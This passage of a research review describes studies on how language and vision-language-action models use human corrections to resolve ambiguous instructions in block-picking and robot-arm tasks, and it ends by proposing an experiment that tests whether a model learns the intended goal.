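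*Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) measured how well models use such corrections without retraining. The model has to pick one of ten blocks from an ambiguous instruction. GPT-4o, now an old model, chose correctly 30% of the time from the instruction alone and 41% of the time when it also saw a wrong choice and the person's correction. People chose correctly 68% and 75% of the time in the same two conditions. Most of the useful information must come from the wording of the correction, because ruling out one block of ten improves a random guess only from 10% to 11%.

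A general-purpose model can also correct a VLA that received the wrong instruction. In *RoboThink* (2026), the robot's instruction swapped two objects, while a supervising model had the user's actual request. The supervisor rewrote the instruction and had the robot undo its steps, which raised success from 52% to 88%. Because the supervisor already had the correct request, it needed the failed attempt only to detect that the robot was pursuing the wrong goal.

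Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, show that the failures a person can fix depend on the kind of correction the robot accepts. A person watches a failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which a program turns into a small change to the VLA's movements. After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, one sentence per failing run raised success with a familiar object from 10 of 30 runs to all 30. But about half of the instructions that two VLAs failed in simulation involved a misunderstanding. Asked for "the middle bowl", for example, a VLA took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row, and a change in movement can't express "the other bowl". The robot also only replays the correction, and Kwon and colleagues leave open whether a policy could retain what the person meant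 and apply it elsewhere.

Researchers could adapt LEAF's comparison to test more directly whether a model learns the intended goal. They could give it an ambiguous request, such as asking for "the cup" when there is a red cup and a blue cup and the red one is wanted. They could tell it only whether each attempt succeeded, then compare retries with and without memory. Once the model delivered the red cup, they could swap the cups' positions and repeat the request. A model that had learned only to try the other side of the table would then take the blue cup.
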